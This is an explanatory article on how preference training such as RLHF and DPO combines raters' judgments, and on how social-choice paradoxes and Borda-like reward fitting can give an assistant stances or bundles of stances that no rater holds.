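# When preference aggregation yields assistant views no actual person holds

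## How do many raters' judgments become one assistant's answer?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini get part of their manner, and some of their apparent opinions, from raters, the people whom companies pay or recruit to judge their answers. A rater usually reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Engineers then adjust the assistant to produce more answers of the kind raters pick, a process called preference training. Preference training combines many raters' judgments into one assistant, much as an election combines many votes into one outcome, and an election's outcome can be something that no voter chose.

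A contested question is one on which informed people disagree because of their values, and not only because some of them are mistaken. One example is whether voting should be compulsory. Australia fines citizens who don't vote, while most democracies make voting optional. The position an assistant's answer takes on a contested question is its stance. A combination of stances on several questions (for compulsory voting, against a lower voting age, for public funding of parties) is a bundle.

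### From text predictor to assistant

Work on an assistant starts from a base model, a network trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how little this resembles a conversation. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Llama 3.1 405B produces George W. Bush's name, followed by text about the governor of Florida, a deadline under a gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through the later stages of training, gives only Bush's name and the dates of his two terms. Given a prompt about compulsory voting, a base model might produce an angry column, a debate transcript or an exam question. It has no stance of its own but can produce any stance that was common in its training text.

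Engineers first train the base model on example questions with good answers, until it reliably responds in the same form as the examples. Raters then choose between answers. Suppose a hundred raters see two answers about compulsory voting. Answer A calls voting a civic duty that the law should enforce, and answer B defends the citizen's right to stay at home. Sixty raters pick A and forty pick B.

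Much of what raters think is lost at this point. Many rating screens let people mark how strongly they prefer an answer, but as Lambert notes, engineers have often reduced these marks to a win or loss before using them. A rater who slightly prefers A then counts as much as one who finds A intolerable and picks B. The raters' reasons are also not recorded. Some of the sixty may have picked A because it was clearer or warmer, without considering electoral law. Each pick also compares only the two answers on the screen. Someone who wants voting to stay voluntary, and who sees two answers in favour of compulsion, will probably pick the milder one, which adds another win for compulsion to the data.

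Engineers fit a reward model to these choices. It is usually a copy of the language model, altered to give each answer a single score, and they tune it until the answers raters picked tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. In the last step, the assistant generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. Because of the penalty, any leaning the model had before it was trained on raters' choices still affects the result. The full sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

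The scores have to cover far more than the raters saw. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of extrapolation: from the answers people judged to new answers, from the questions in the data to new questions, and from the sampled raters to a wider public. So an assistant's stance on compulsory voting may come from judgments about jury service or taxes, possibly without any rater having compared two answers about compulsory voting.

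*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a popular alternative, DPO, which trains the assistant directly on the raters' pairs without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. DPO pursues the same mathematical objective as RLHF, and the score is implicit in the assistant's own probabilities. For the question of unheld views, the two methods are similar. Both use a pool of choices, usually without any record of which rater made which, and produce one model for everybody. Both also assume that a single score per answer lies behind the choices, usually through the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. Halpern and colleagues point out that this amounts to adopting a voting rule that, under ideal conditions,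 ranks answers by their average success against all rivals, as the Borda count does.

Lambert describes RLHF as one part of a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. AI models now supply some of the comparisons that people used to make, and outsiders don't know the balance of human and AI judgments in the latest assistants. Replacing raters with an AI judge still leaves the problem of combining views. In constitutional AI, the judge compares answers against a written list of principles. Someone has to decide what goes on the list, and Halpern and colleagues observe that the list is itself the product of aggregation.

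### When disagreement counts as noise

Engineers usually assume that there is one true reward function and that human choices reflect it with some noise, as Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) explain in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. This assumption treats raters as interchangeable, like slightly faulty thermometers in one room. If sixty raters pick answer A and forty pick answer B, engineers treat the forty choices as errors, or at most as a sign that A is only a little better.

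Combining raters' judgments into one answer is sensible for many questions. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half the population believes. A good assistant should know about it but should not assert it in half of its answers. Conitzer and colleagues also note from the literature on voting that pooling many judgments tends to improve accuracy on matters of fact. Whether compulsory voting raises turnout is one such matter. Whether voting should be compulsory is also partly a factual question, but even when raters agree on the facts, some will put the duty to vote first and others the liberty not to. Adding more raters would measure that split more precisely but would not resolve it.

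Raters can also disagree for reasons other than error or differing values. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practically useful to a third. Two raters who agree entirely about elections could choose differently between A and B for that reason alone.

How to interpret the split also depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that developers tend to conflate, and standard RLHF aggregates the ratings the same way in all three. In the first, raters extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for. If the raters are applying a company policy on political questions, then forty of them have misapplied it, and it is fair to treat their picks as noise. In the second, raters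 provide evidence. When the evidence concerns what a community thinks, the sixty–forty split is the finding, and rounding it to "A" discards it. In the third, raters have authority, like a small legislature whose decision binds the developer. The forty are then a defeated minority, and the developer owes them a fair procedure. Coyne adds that raters could have this authority only if they were a random or representative sample of the population, and that the developer would probably also have to consent to be bound.

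### Five ways for a view to lack holders

In the strict sense, an unheld view is a stance or combination of stances that no one in the relevant population holds. The looser phrase "a view no one holds" covers at least five different things, some of which don't meet this definition.

Aggregation can produce a midpoint that few people would choose. For example, if half the raters want real fines for non-voters and half want no compulsory voting law, the assistant might recommend a law without penalties. Political scientists have long debated a similar problem, which is whether people who score in the middle of a left–right scale actually hold moderate views. Broockman (2015), in *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation*, argues that the score measures how consistently liberal or conservative a person's positions are across issues, not support for moderate policies. Someone with strongly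 liberal views on some issues and strongly conservative views on others can therefore score as a centrist. But Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Moderates*, conclude that most Americans who give a mixture of liberal and conservative answers are genuine centrists. The number of people who hold a midpoint view may therefore be large or small, and has to be checked for each question.

A bundle of views can also be one that nobody holds even though each view in it is popular. Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker, who described this "paradox of multiple elections" in 1998, found a real case in Los Angeles County, where in 1990 none of about 1.8 million voters chose the combination of results that won on 28 ballot propositions. That combination meets the strict definition, but 28 yes-or-no questions allow about 268 million combinations, so most of them must go unchosen. An assistant answers far more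 than 28 contested questions, so it would be very surprising if anyone shared all its answers. The test is more informative when applied to a few related questions.

Combining raters' judgments can produce an unusual bundle of stances or, worse, stances that contradict one another. Suppose three raters agree that voting should be compulsory if, and only if, low turnout distorts government and the state may rightly force people to vote. The first rater accepts both conditions and favours compulsion. The second accepts only the point about turnout, the third accepts only the point about the state, and both oppose compulsion. Each rater is consistent, but two of the three accept each condition and two of the three reject the conclusion that follows from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes the same pattern in a three-judge court,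 where majorities find that a contract forbade an act, that the defendant did it, and that the defendant is not liable. A person could hold all the majority views in either case only by being inconsistent.

Making a group seem more uniform than it is differs from expressing a view that no one holds. If 55 percent of young adults favour compulsory voting and an assistant reports that young people support it, millions of people do hold that view, but the report hides the disagreement among them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Durmus and colleagues that human preferences vary substantially more than the responses of various language models. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, suggests that averaging in reward models makes value judgments look like facts. The paper presents this as a hypothesis because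 its own evidence comes from one dataset and one family of models.

Finally, a stance may rest on answers from people who had no settled opinion. A rater who has never thought about compulsory voting picks one response today because it reads well, and might pick the other next month. Ghafouri and colleagues trace the idea to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that on several issues the same people gave close to random answers when interviewed again months later. Someone may sincerely hold the resulting stance, but the raters behind it did not, so the problem arises before their choices are combined.

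### Who could hold it

To say that a view has holders, we need some idea of who would count. A constituency here means a set of real people who share a stance or a bundle. There are three obvious candidates for the constituency, and whether the same assistant's views have holders depends on which one we use.

The smallest unit of comparison is a single individual. In the strict sense, a view is held if even one person sincerely holds it. This test is easy to pass on one question but nearly impossible on fifty, because the same person would have to share all fifty answers. Passing it also shows little about fairness to anyone else. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, separate fit to an individual from representation of a population because a system can predict one user's preferences well without showing how it handles disagreement among the rest.

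A party platform is a convenient standard of comparison because it is a written set of positions that people will defend and answer for. But very few people may accept every position in a published set. In the Los Angeles vote, the *Los Angeles Times* printed a recommendation on every proposition. Brams and colleagues report that 0.29 percent of voters matched the full list, which was still the fifth most common ballot.

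Researchers mostly use demographic groups, because surveys already sort people that way. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023), for instance, compared the answers of nine language models with those of the American public and of groups within it. A demographic group is a constituency only as far as its members agree, and Wu and Bodhwani warn against assuming that a demographic label comes with a standard viewpoint. They also show how much the choice of group can matter. If 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of another, equally large group favour an option, a model that swaps the two figures will match the overall 50 percent exactly but miss each group by 60 points. Dividing people into smaller groups reveals such errors, until the groups contain too few respondents for reliable measurement.

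Whether anyone holds an assistant's view also depends on which population we search. Conitzer and colleagues propose starting with the stakeholders, meaning everyone the system affects, and then choosing raters who can represent them. The projects they list instead recruited raters mainly through labour platforms and contractors such as Mechanical Turk, Upwork and Scale AI. An assistant's stance on compulsory voting could therefore be common among its raters but rare in the country where a user asks about it, or the reverse.

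## Can a fair vote choose a position that has no supporters?

A majority vote on one yes-or-no question always picks the answer that most voters gave. A vote can choose a position with no supporters only if a question has more than two possible answers or the vote covers several questions. Both conditions apply to an assistant, because it can take a position anywhere between two camps and it answers questions on almost everything.

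### One question with many possible answers

Suppose five raters say how large the fine for not voting should be, and they answer 0, 0, 20, 60 and 100 dollars. The average is 36 dollars, which none of them proposed. The median, the middle answer when all five are sorted, is 20 dollars. The median is always somebody's answer when the number of people is odd, but when it is even there are two middle answers, and averaging them can give a figure that nobody chose.

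Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, point out that the median also has a democratic justification, because it is the only figure that one majority considers not too high and another considers not too low. Three of the five raters would call the average fine of 36 dollars too high. Averaging also gives raters a reason to exaggerate. If the rater who wants 100 dollars asks for 1,000 instead, the average rises to 216 dollars while the median stays at 20.

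An average can move away from someone who comes to agree with it. If half of a group answers 10 and the other half answers 20, the average is 15. If one member then changes their answer from 10 to 15, the average rises above 15.

The median guarantees only one supporter, though. If 50 people want no fine, 50 want a fine of 100 dollars and one wants a fine of 40 dollars, the median is 40 dollars. That view passes the strict test for being held, but only one of the 101 people supports it.

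### Several questions at once

The guarantee also covers only one question at a time. The smallest example that Brams and colleagues give of their paradox of multiple elections has three voters filling three offices, but the same paradox can arise when three raters vote on three policies. One rater supports compulsory voting and a lower voting age but opposes public funding of political parties. Another supports compulsory voting and public funding but opposes the lower age. The third supports the lower age and public funding but opposes compulsory voting. Each policy wins by two votes to one, though nobody supports all three.

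With so few voters, four other combinations have no supporters either. Brams and colleagues therefore built a case with 13 voters, the smallest number for which the winning combination is the only one that nobody chose. Their voters pick a Democrat (D) or a Republican (R) for president, senator and representative. The table below replaces the offices with three policies, where D means support and R means opposition.

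| Combination | Compulsory voting | Lower voting age | Public funding of parties | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDD | for | for | for | 3 |
| DDR | for | for | against | 1 |
| DRD | for | against | for | 1 |
| RDD | against | for | for | 0 |
| DRR | for | against | against | 1 |
| RDR | against | for | against | 3 |
| RRD | against | against | for | 3 |
| RRR | against | against | against | 1 |
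| **Majority** | **against, 7–6** | **for, 7–6** | **for, 7–6** | |

The winner is RDD, which combines no compulsory voting with a lower voting age and public funding. Its votes come mainly from the nine people who chose DDD, RDR or RRD, each of whom agrees with RDD on two of the three policies.

Brams and colleagues show that voting question by question amounts to a points system. Each voter gives 3 points to their own combination, 1 to any that differs from it on one question, −1 to any that differs on two, and −3 to its opposite. RDD gets 3 points in total, while the three most popular combinations get 1 each. This points system is a form of Borda count, which the usual reward models also resemble, so the same result could occur if the 13 voters were raters.

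A combination that no voter holds may still be a good compromise. Brams and colleagues stress that RDD is nobody's first choice but that most voters might prefer it to the alternatives. RDD gives nine of the 13 voters at least two of the three things they want, while DDD, RDR and RRD would each do that for only five.

Conversely, a combination can have committed supporters and still be unpopular. Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, describe five voters and three proposals. Two voters support all three proposals, and the other three each support a different one. Every proposal passes by three votes to two, yet those other three voters each oppose two of the three proposals and would vote against the package as a whole. This is Anscombe's paradox, and counting how many people hold the combined view would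 not reveal it.

If everyone answers every question, the paradox of multiple elections can occur only with three or more yes-or-no questions. With two questions, more than half of the voters support each winning answer, so at least one voter must support both. With three, there may be no voter who supports all the winning answers.

### Why the number of questions matters

The length of the ballot explains much of the Los Angeles County result, in which none of about 1.8 million voters matched all 28 outcomes. Three yes-or-no questions allow eight combinations, ten allow 1,024, and 21 or more allow more combinations than there were voters. Skipping even one proposition also kept a voter from matching the winning combination, and between 7 and 16 percent of voters skipped each one. Brams and colleagues did not find the result surprising.

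Three related propositions on the same ballot, all to borrow money for environmental purposes, make a better test. The county's voters approved two and rejected one. That combination did have supporters, but fewer than 6 percent of voters, at most about 108,000 people, had chosen it, and it ranked fifth among the eight possible combinations. About half of the voters had voted the same way on all three propositions, 26 percent for and 25 percent against.

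Something similar happened in the US House of Representatives in 1993, when it passed both President Clinton's budget and the North American Free Trade Agreement. Only 18 percent of members voted for both, while 36 percent supported only the trade agreement and 32 percent only the budget. In these real cases with two or three questions, few people held the winning combination, though some did. An assistant's answers to a handful of related questions might likewise match the views of only a small minority.

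### Majorities that contradict each other

So far a voter could have held the winning combination without any inconsistency. The example of three raters and compulsory voting in the previous section was worse, because majorities accepted both conditions for a policy and rejected the policy itself. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Dietrich and List illustrate it with three experts who make judgments about the year 2050:

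| | Greenhouse gases will exceed 650 parts per million | If they do, the Arctic Ocean will be ice-free | The Arctic Ocean will be ice-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Second expert | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Third expert | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Majority view | accepts | accepts | rejects |

Each expert is consistent. The majority accepts a premise, accepts that the premise leads to a conclusion, and denies the conclusion.

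The same thing can happen with numbers, and using medians doesn't prevent it. In another of Dietrich and List's examples, three experts estimate a country's productivity per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the other two:

| | GDP per worker (euros) | Workers | GDP (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
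| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,900 billion |
| Average | 103,000 | 30 million | about 3,016 billion |

Multiplying the median productivity by the median number of workers gives 2,756 billion euros, but the median estimate of GDP is 2,900 billion. The averages are inconsistent too, since they imply a GDP of 3,090 billion. Each median is some expert's own estimate, but no one could hold all three without contradiction.

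*The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (Grandi, 2018) shows that contradictory outcomes are closely related to outcomes no voter holds. If every voter obeys some rule of consistency and the majority outcome breaks it, then no voter can have chosen that outcome. Conversely, for any outcome that no voter chose, there is a rule that every voter obeys and the outcome breaks. In the example with three raters and three policies, the rule might be that the budget covers only two of the policies. If the budget really has that limit, the majority has approved something impossible; otherwise, the combination is just one that no rater chose.

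Grandi also proves that, with an odd number of voters, majorities always respect a rule that every voter respects if it can be broken down into requirements that each involve at most two questions. An example is the requirement that anyone who supports fines for not voting must also support compulsory voting. To break it, one majority would have to support fines and another would have to oppose compulsory voting. Those majorities would share at least one member, who would already have broken the rule. But majorities can break a requirement that inherently ties three questions together, even if no voter does. Majority cycles, in which a group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, arise for the same reason.

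### The impossibility theorem and its escapes

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that the difficulty is not specific to majority voting. Their theorem applies to two or more people who judge at least two separate propositions, P and Q, as well as "P and Q" and its negation. Each person's judgments are complete, meaning that the person accepts either each proposition or its negation. They are consistent, so nobody accepts both. And they are deductively closed, so everyone accepts whatever follows from the propositions they accept. No procedure can always produce group judgments with these same properties while meeting three conditions:

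- *Universal domain*: the procedure works for every possible mix of such individual judgments.
- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference which person holds which judgments.
- *Systematicity*: the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on people's verdicts on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

An example with three people shows why. Suppose one accepts both P and Q, another accepts only P, and the third accepts only Q. Then P, Q and "not both P and Q" each have two supporters, so anonymity and systematicity require the group to treat them alike. If the group accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", which implies P, which it has rejected.

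Dietrich and List extend the result to numerical answers, for any problem in which a constraint inherently ties three or more questions together. They show that no rule can satisfy six conditions at once. Universal domain, anonymity and consistent results carry over from the original result. Three weaker conditions replace systematicity: the rule must decide each question separately, must not favour one of two rival views over the other, and must not change its result when another person comes to support that result.

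Every workable procedure therefore drops at least one condition, and List and Pettit discuss the options. A group can drop universal domain and hope that its members' opinions follow a pattern that keeps majorities consistent. It can also drop anonymity and let one person decide, though that person may be the only one who holds the resulting position.

Dropping systematicity allows a group to vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion from them. This keeps the group consistent, but even on a single yes-or-no question it can produce a view that no member holds. List and Pettit imagine three employees who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree that they should do so if and only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these points and accepts the other two. Each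 point therefore wins by two votes to one, which commits the group to giving up the pay rise even though all three employees oppose it. The result also depends on which propositions the group treats as premises, and members may disagree about that.

Another way to drop systematicity is to adopt the complete set of judgments that the most people submitted, rather than deciding question by question. Dietrich and List call this the global plurality rule. It always selects a set that somebody holds, though perhaps not one that many people hold. In Los Angeles, the most common ballot, with 1.75 percent of the vote, left all 28 propositions blank. The next most common, with 1.72 percent, had a no vote on every proposition.

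A group can also give up completeness and take a position only where agreement is very broad. List and Pettit report that, with *k* propositions to decide, the group's judgments are sure to be consistent if each requires the support of more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the members. This threshold also ensures that at least one member agrees with every proposition the group accepts. Fewer than one member in *k* dissents from each, so even if nobody dissents twice, some member dissents from none. With three propositions the threshold is two thirds, but with 28 it is over 96 percent, and the group would have no position on most disputed matters.

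The remaining options are to accept contradictions or to refuse to accept what follows from the group's own judgments. List and Pettit doubt that any group would want either, because such judgments could hardly guide action.

### When the paradoxes fade

Some patterns of opinion avoid these problems. List (2002) describes one in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*. People can be lined up from left to right so that, on every proposition, all the supporters are on one side of some point and all the opponents are on the other. The point can differ between propositions. If the number of people is odd, the person in the middle is always in the majority, because any majority extends from one end of the line at least as far as the middle. The majority's judgments therefore match that person's on every proposition, so they are consistent and at least one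 person holds them all.

This might happen when people disagree about policy but agree that the dispute runs from, say, most liberal to most conservative. The condition is demanding. Three questions have at most three dividing points on the line, so they allow only four different combinations of answers, and the 13 voters hold seven. Twenty-eight questions allow at most 29. In Los Angeles, the fifth most common ballot had only 0.29 percent of the vote, so the 29 most common ballots together must have covered less than 15 percent of voters. List notes that the condition is sufficient but not necessary for majorities to be consistent.

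Opinions may also follow one dimension on economic questions and another on social ones. List shows that majorities remain consistent if the propositions fall into logically unrelated groups and people can be ordered along a single dimension within each group. But the person in the middle on economic questions may not be in the middle on social ones, so the combined majority view can be consistent even though nobody holds it.

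Broad agreement can prevent Anscombe's paradox. Baharav and colleagues explain that it can't occur if the majorities average at least three quarters of the vote across the questions. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) gives another sufficient condition, that any two voters differ on less than about 41 percent of the questions. But even large majorities can produce a set of results that no voter fully supports. If four people vote on four questions and each dissents on a different one, every majority is three to one and nobody agrees with all four results.

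Adding people to a group may raise or lower the risk that its majority judgments are inconsistent. List (2002), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, calculated how often majorities accept two premises but reject the conclusion that follows from them, assuming that people judge independently. If each person is equally likely to accept both premises, only the first, only the second, or neither, this happens in about 9 percent of three-person groups and 25 percent of very large ones. Small changes in these probabilities can greatly change the risk. If each person has a 30 percent chance of accepting both premises, a 25 percent chance of accepting only the first, a 25 percent chance of accepting only the second, and a 20 percent chance of accepting neither, the risk is 11 percent with three people and over 99 percent with 1,001. If the chance of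 accepting both premises is instead 55 percent, with 20 percent for each premise alone, the risk with 1,001 people is below 0.1 percent.

In general, a large group is almost certain to contradict itself if most people accept each premise but fewer than half accept both. The risk drops sharply if the same people tend to accept both premises.

Majorities can also become consistent because they converge on the truth. Dietrich and List prove that, under ideal conditions, the median answer to every question becomes more accurate as a group grows, and contradictions disappear because the truth is consistent. The conditions are that people judge independently and that, on every question, each person is more likely than not to avoid guessing too high and more likely than not to avoid guessing too low. Dietrich and List call these conditions very unrealistic. They are demanding even for simple factual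 questions, because they apply to conclusions as well as premises. Someone who has an independent 60 percent chance of recognising each of two true premises has only a 36 percent chance of accepting both. On a contested question, there may be no independent fact for answers to converge on.

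## What does the standard training method do when raters disagree?

Fitting a reward model to raters' choices works like an election under the Borda count, so a combination of stances that no rater holds can get the highest score.

### From choices to scores

The Bradley–Terry formula turns the gap between two scores into a chance of winning. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of answers A and B, and exp(x) means the number e raised to the power x, then

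P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50 percent chance of being preferred. The answer with the higher reward has a 73 percent chance if the gap is 1 and an 88 percent chance if the gap is 2.

To fit the rewards, engineers look for the values that make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible. They do this by minimising a loss, which is a sum of penalties with one term for each comparison:

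log(1 + exp(−(r(winner) − r(loser))))

The penalty is 0.13 if the model scores the winner 2 points above the loser and 2.13 if it scores the winner 2 points below.

In the earlier example, sixty raters picked an answer in favour of compulsory voting and forty picked one against it. Widening the gap in favour of compulsion lowers the penalty on sixty comparisons and raises it on forty. The total penalty is lowest at a gap of about 0.41, where the formula predicts that the answer for compulsion wins 60 percent of the time. The result would be the same if, instead of two camps, there were a hundred undecided people who would each pick that answer six times out of ten.

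### Why the scores follow the Borda count

When there are many answers, the rewards have to fit many comparisons at once. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when raters differ in ways the reward model's input doesn't capture, the fitted rewards rank answers by their Borda scores. An answer's Borda score is the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over raters and rival answers, with ties counted as half a win. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof and trace its central equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

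Take the best-fitting rewards and imagine raising one answer's reward slightly. The penalty falls on the comparisons that the answer won and rises on those it lost. Each comparison pulls on the reward in proportion to how unexpected its result was. If the formula gave the answer a 90 percent chance, a win pulls its reward up with a force of 0.1 and a loss pulls it down with a force of 0.9. At the best fit these pulls cancel, which happens exactly when the answer's predicted share of wins equals its actual share:

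Borda(y) = the average, over all rivals z, of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z))))

The right-hand side depends on answer y only through its reward, and it increases with that reward. If we count each answer as tying with itself, every answer is compared with the same set of answers. So one answer has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher reward.

The proof assumes unlimited data, so that the true share of raters on each side is known for every pair of answers. It also assumes that each answer's score can change without affecting any other's. Neither assumption holds for real reward models, which are trained on a small sample of comparisons and compute every score from the same internal parameters. The proof also requires the best-fitting rewards to be finite. Siththaranjan and colleagues guarantee this by adding a small penalty on large rewards, because otherwise an answer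 that always won would get an infinite one.

DPO has the same property. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) divided each answer's probability after DPO training by its probability before. They proved that, with enough data, this ratio ranks answers by Borda score.

### Why widely acceptable answers win

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a Borda score is also an average of ranks. An answer's score is the share of rival answers that a rater places below it, averaged over all raters. An answer that everyone places above 70 percent of its rivals scores 0.70. An answer that 60 percent of raters put at the top and 40 percent put at the bottom scores lower, at about 0.60, even though a majority thinks nothing is better.

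The researchers tested this in a simple simulation. We can read its hidden factor as a split of raters into two equal groups. Most answers had the same value for both groups, between 0 and 0.8. The rest were worth between 1.6 and 2 to one group and nothing to the other. An answer worth 0.79 to everyone has a Borda score of 0.89. An answer worth 1.8 to half the raters and 0 to the rest has a higher average value, 0.9, but a Borda score of only 0.50. The rewards from standard training closely matched the Borda scores, not the average values.

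Halpern and colleagues describe the effect as a preference for the compromise that no group strongly objects to. They also report the classic criticism that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, one third of users strongly want long summaries, one third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium length. Medium length has the lowest average value, but it wins about 50.3 percent of comparisons against either alternative, so DPO ranks it first.

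Shirali and colleagues also used a Pew Research Center survey in which 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, choosing from four answers that ranged from "very likely" to "not at all likely". Using a standard model of choice, the researchers estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and people with no party leaning valued each answer. The third answer had the highest Borda score, although each group ranked it only second or third. Some individuals had certainly chosen that answer, so it was a view that people held. The researchers did not train an assistant on these estimates.

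### Thirteen raters and a bundle nobody holds

We can use the 13 voters from the previous section to test whether this kind of compromise can be a view that nobody holds. Suppose they are raters comparing answers, and each answer is a bundle of stances on compulsory voting, a lower voting age and public funding of parties. As before, D means support for a policy and R means opposition. Each rater picks the bundle that matches their views on more of the three questions. If two bundles match equally often, each gets half a win. All eight bundles are equally likely to appear as rivals.

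A rater's own bundle beats the seven others and ties with itself, scoring 7.5 points out of 8. A bundle that differs from it on one question scores 5.5, one that differs on two scores 2.5, and the opposite bundle scores 0.5. With 13 raters, each bundle's total is out of 104 points.

| Bundle | Raters who hold it | Points out of 104 | Borda score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDD | 0 | 57.5 | 0.553 | 0.21 |
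| RRR, DDR, DRD | 1 each | 52.5 each | 0.505 | 0.02 |
| DDD, RDR, RRD | 3 each | 51.5 each | 0.495 | −0.02 |
| DRR | 1 | 46.5 | 0.447 | −0.21 |

RDD, the only bundle that nobody holds, gets the highest reward. Nine of the 13 raters differ from it on just one question. The three most popular bundles rank below three bundles with one holder each.

This result is closely related to the points system that Brams and colleagues found underlies question-by-question voting. In that system, a bundle's total is the sum of its winning and losing margins on the separate questions, so the bundle that takes the majority's side on every question scores highest. Its points fall in equal steps, while the raters' comparisons award 7.5, 5.5, 2.5 or 0.5 points, with a larger step in the middle. Both systems rank RDD first here, but they order the other bundles differently.

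Borda count and question-by-question voting can also pick different winners. Suppose there are seven raters, of whom four hold DDD, two hold RDR and one holds RRD. A majority supports each policy, so voting question by question would choose DDD, the view four raters hold. But DDD has a Borda score of 0.670, while RDD, which again nobody holds, scores 0.688. RDD differs from every rater's bundle on exactly one question, while DDD differs on two questions from the bundles of the three raters who don't hold it.

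In practice, raters rarely compare whole bundles, because people usually ask an assistant about one issue at a time. If the 13 raters judged the three questions separately, the seven-to-six majorities would again make the assistant lean towards RDD, even though no rater would have seen that combination.

These examples prove that standard training can favour a view that nobody holds. We can't infer from them how often it does, because we chose the raters' opinions to produce the result and assumed that the raters cared only about agreement.

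### How training magnifies small gaps

RDD leads its nearest rivals by less than 0.2 in reward, which looks harmless. The last step of training can turn that lead into near-certainty. In the ideal case, Halpern and colleagues explain, the trained assistant's probability of giving an answer is proportional to

(probability in the starting model) × exp(β × reward)

The number β sets how hard training pushes towards high rewards and away from the starting model. (Many papers use its inverse instead.) Because the reward is in the exponent, each increase in β multiplies the advantage of the top answer.

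Suppose the starting model gives each of the eight bundles a 12.5 percent chance. The chance of RDD rises to about 15 percent with β at 1, 57 percent at 10, and 92 percent at 20. A β of 10 corresponds to the default setting in Rafailov and colleagues' DPO experiments. Judging the three questions separately hardly changes the outcome. With β at 10, the assistant would take the majority's side on each question 82 percent of the time, and on all three about 56 percent of the time.

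An unheld view is still most likely to dominate when the starting model already produces it fairly often. If the starting model had produced RDD only 1 percent of the time and split the rest evenly among the other bundles, a β of 10 would raise RDD to only about 9 percent.

### Taking majority labels first

Developers sometimes collect several judgments of the same pair of answers and keep only the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. Halpern and colleagues say many prominent systems use this method. A seven-to-six split then produces the same label as a unanimous choice, and the voting rule changes from Borda to Copeland, which ranks answers by how many other answers they beat in head-to-head majority votes.

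Copeland is better at respecting majorities. Among the seven raters above, it would choose DDD, the bundle that four of them hold. But it would not help with the 13 raters, because RDD, which none of them holds, is the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every rival in a head-to-head majority vote. With ties counted as half, RDD beats six of its rivals by seven to six and DRR by nine to four. Majority labels can therefore remove some unheld views, but not those that majorities prefer to each alternative.

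Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, argue that ordinary RLHF already respects majorities in practice. They prove that the fitted reward model ranks the Condorcet winner first, if there is one. If majority preferences form a complete ranking without cycles, the model reproduces it. The proof assumes that exactly one rater judges each pair of answers. Every pair then has a result of 100 to 0, and Borda and Copeland give the same ranking, so this is consistent with the Borda result. Xiao and colleagues consider the assumption realistic because a second rater for every pair would double the cost of labelling. They also call the agreement with majorities largely incidental, and suggest that developers who collect several judgments per pair use majority labels.

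With one label per pair, however, the "majority" is a single person. The theorem concerns the winner in the dataset, which need not be the winner among all the raters. If we pick one of the 13 raters at random for each comparison, RDD has a seven in 13 chance of beating each of six rivals and a nine in 13 chance of beating DRR. Its chance of winning all seven comparisons, and so being the Condorcet winner in the data, is under 2 percent. The theorem also assumes that each answer's score can be set independently. A real reward model gives similar answers similar scores, so it effectively pools the labels from many similar comparisons. That should move its ranking back towards Borda, though the theorem doesn't cover this case.

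### When near-duplicates change the winner

An answer's Borda score depends on which other answers it is compared with. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equal groups of users and three possible answers. Raising the third answer's share of the comparisons from 2 to 4 percent reverses DPO's ranking of the other two, even though no user's preferences change. Collecting more data of the same kind would not fix this.

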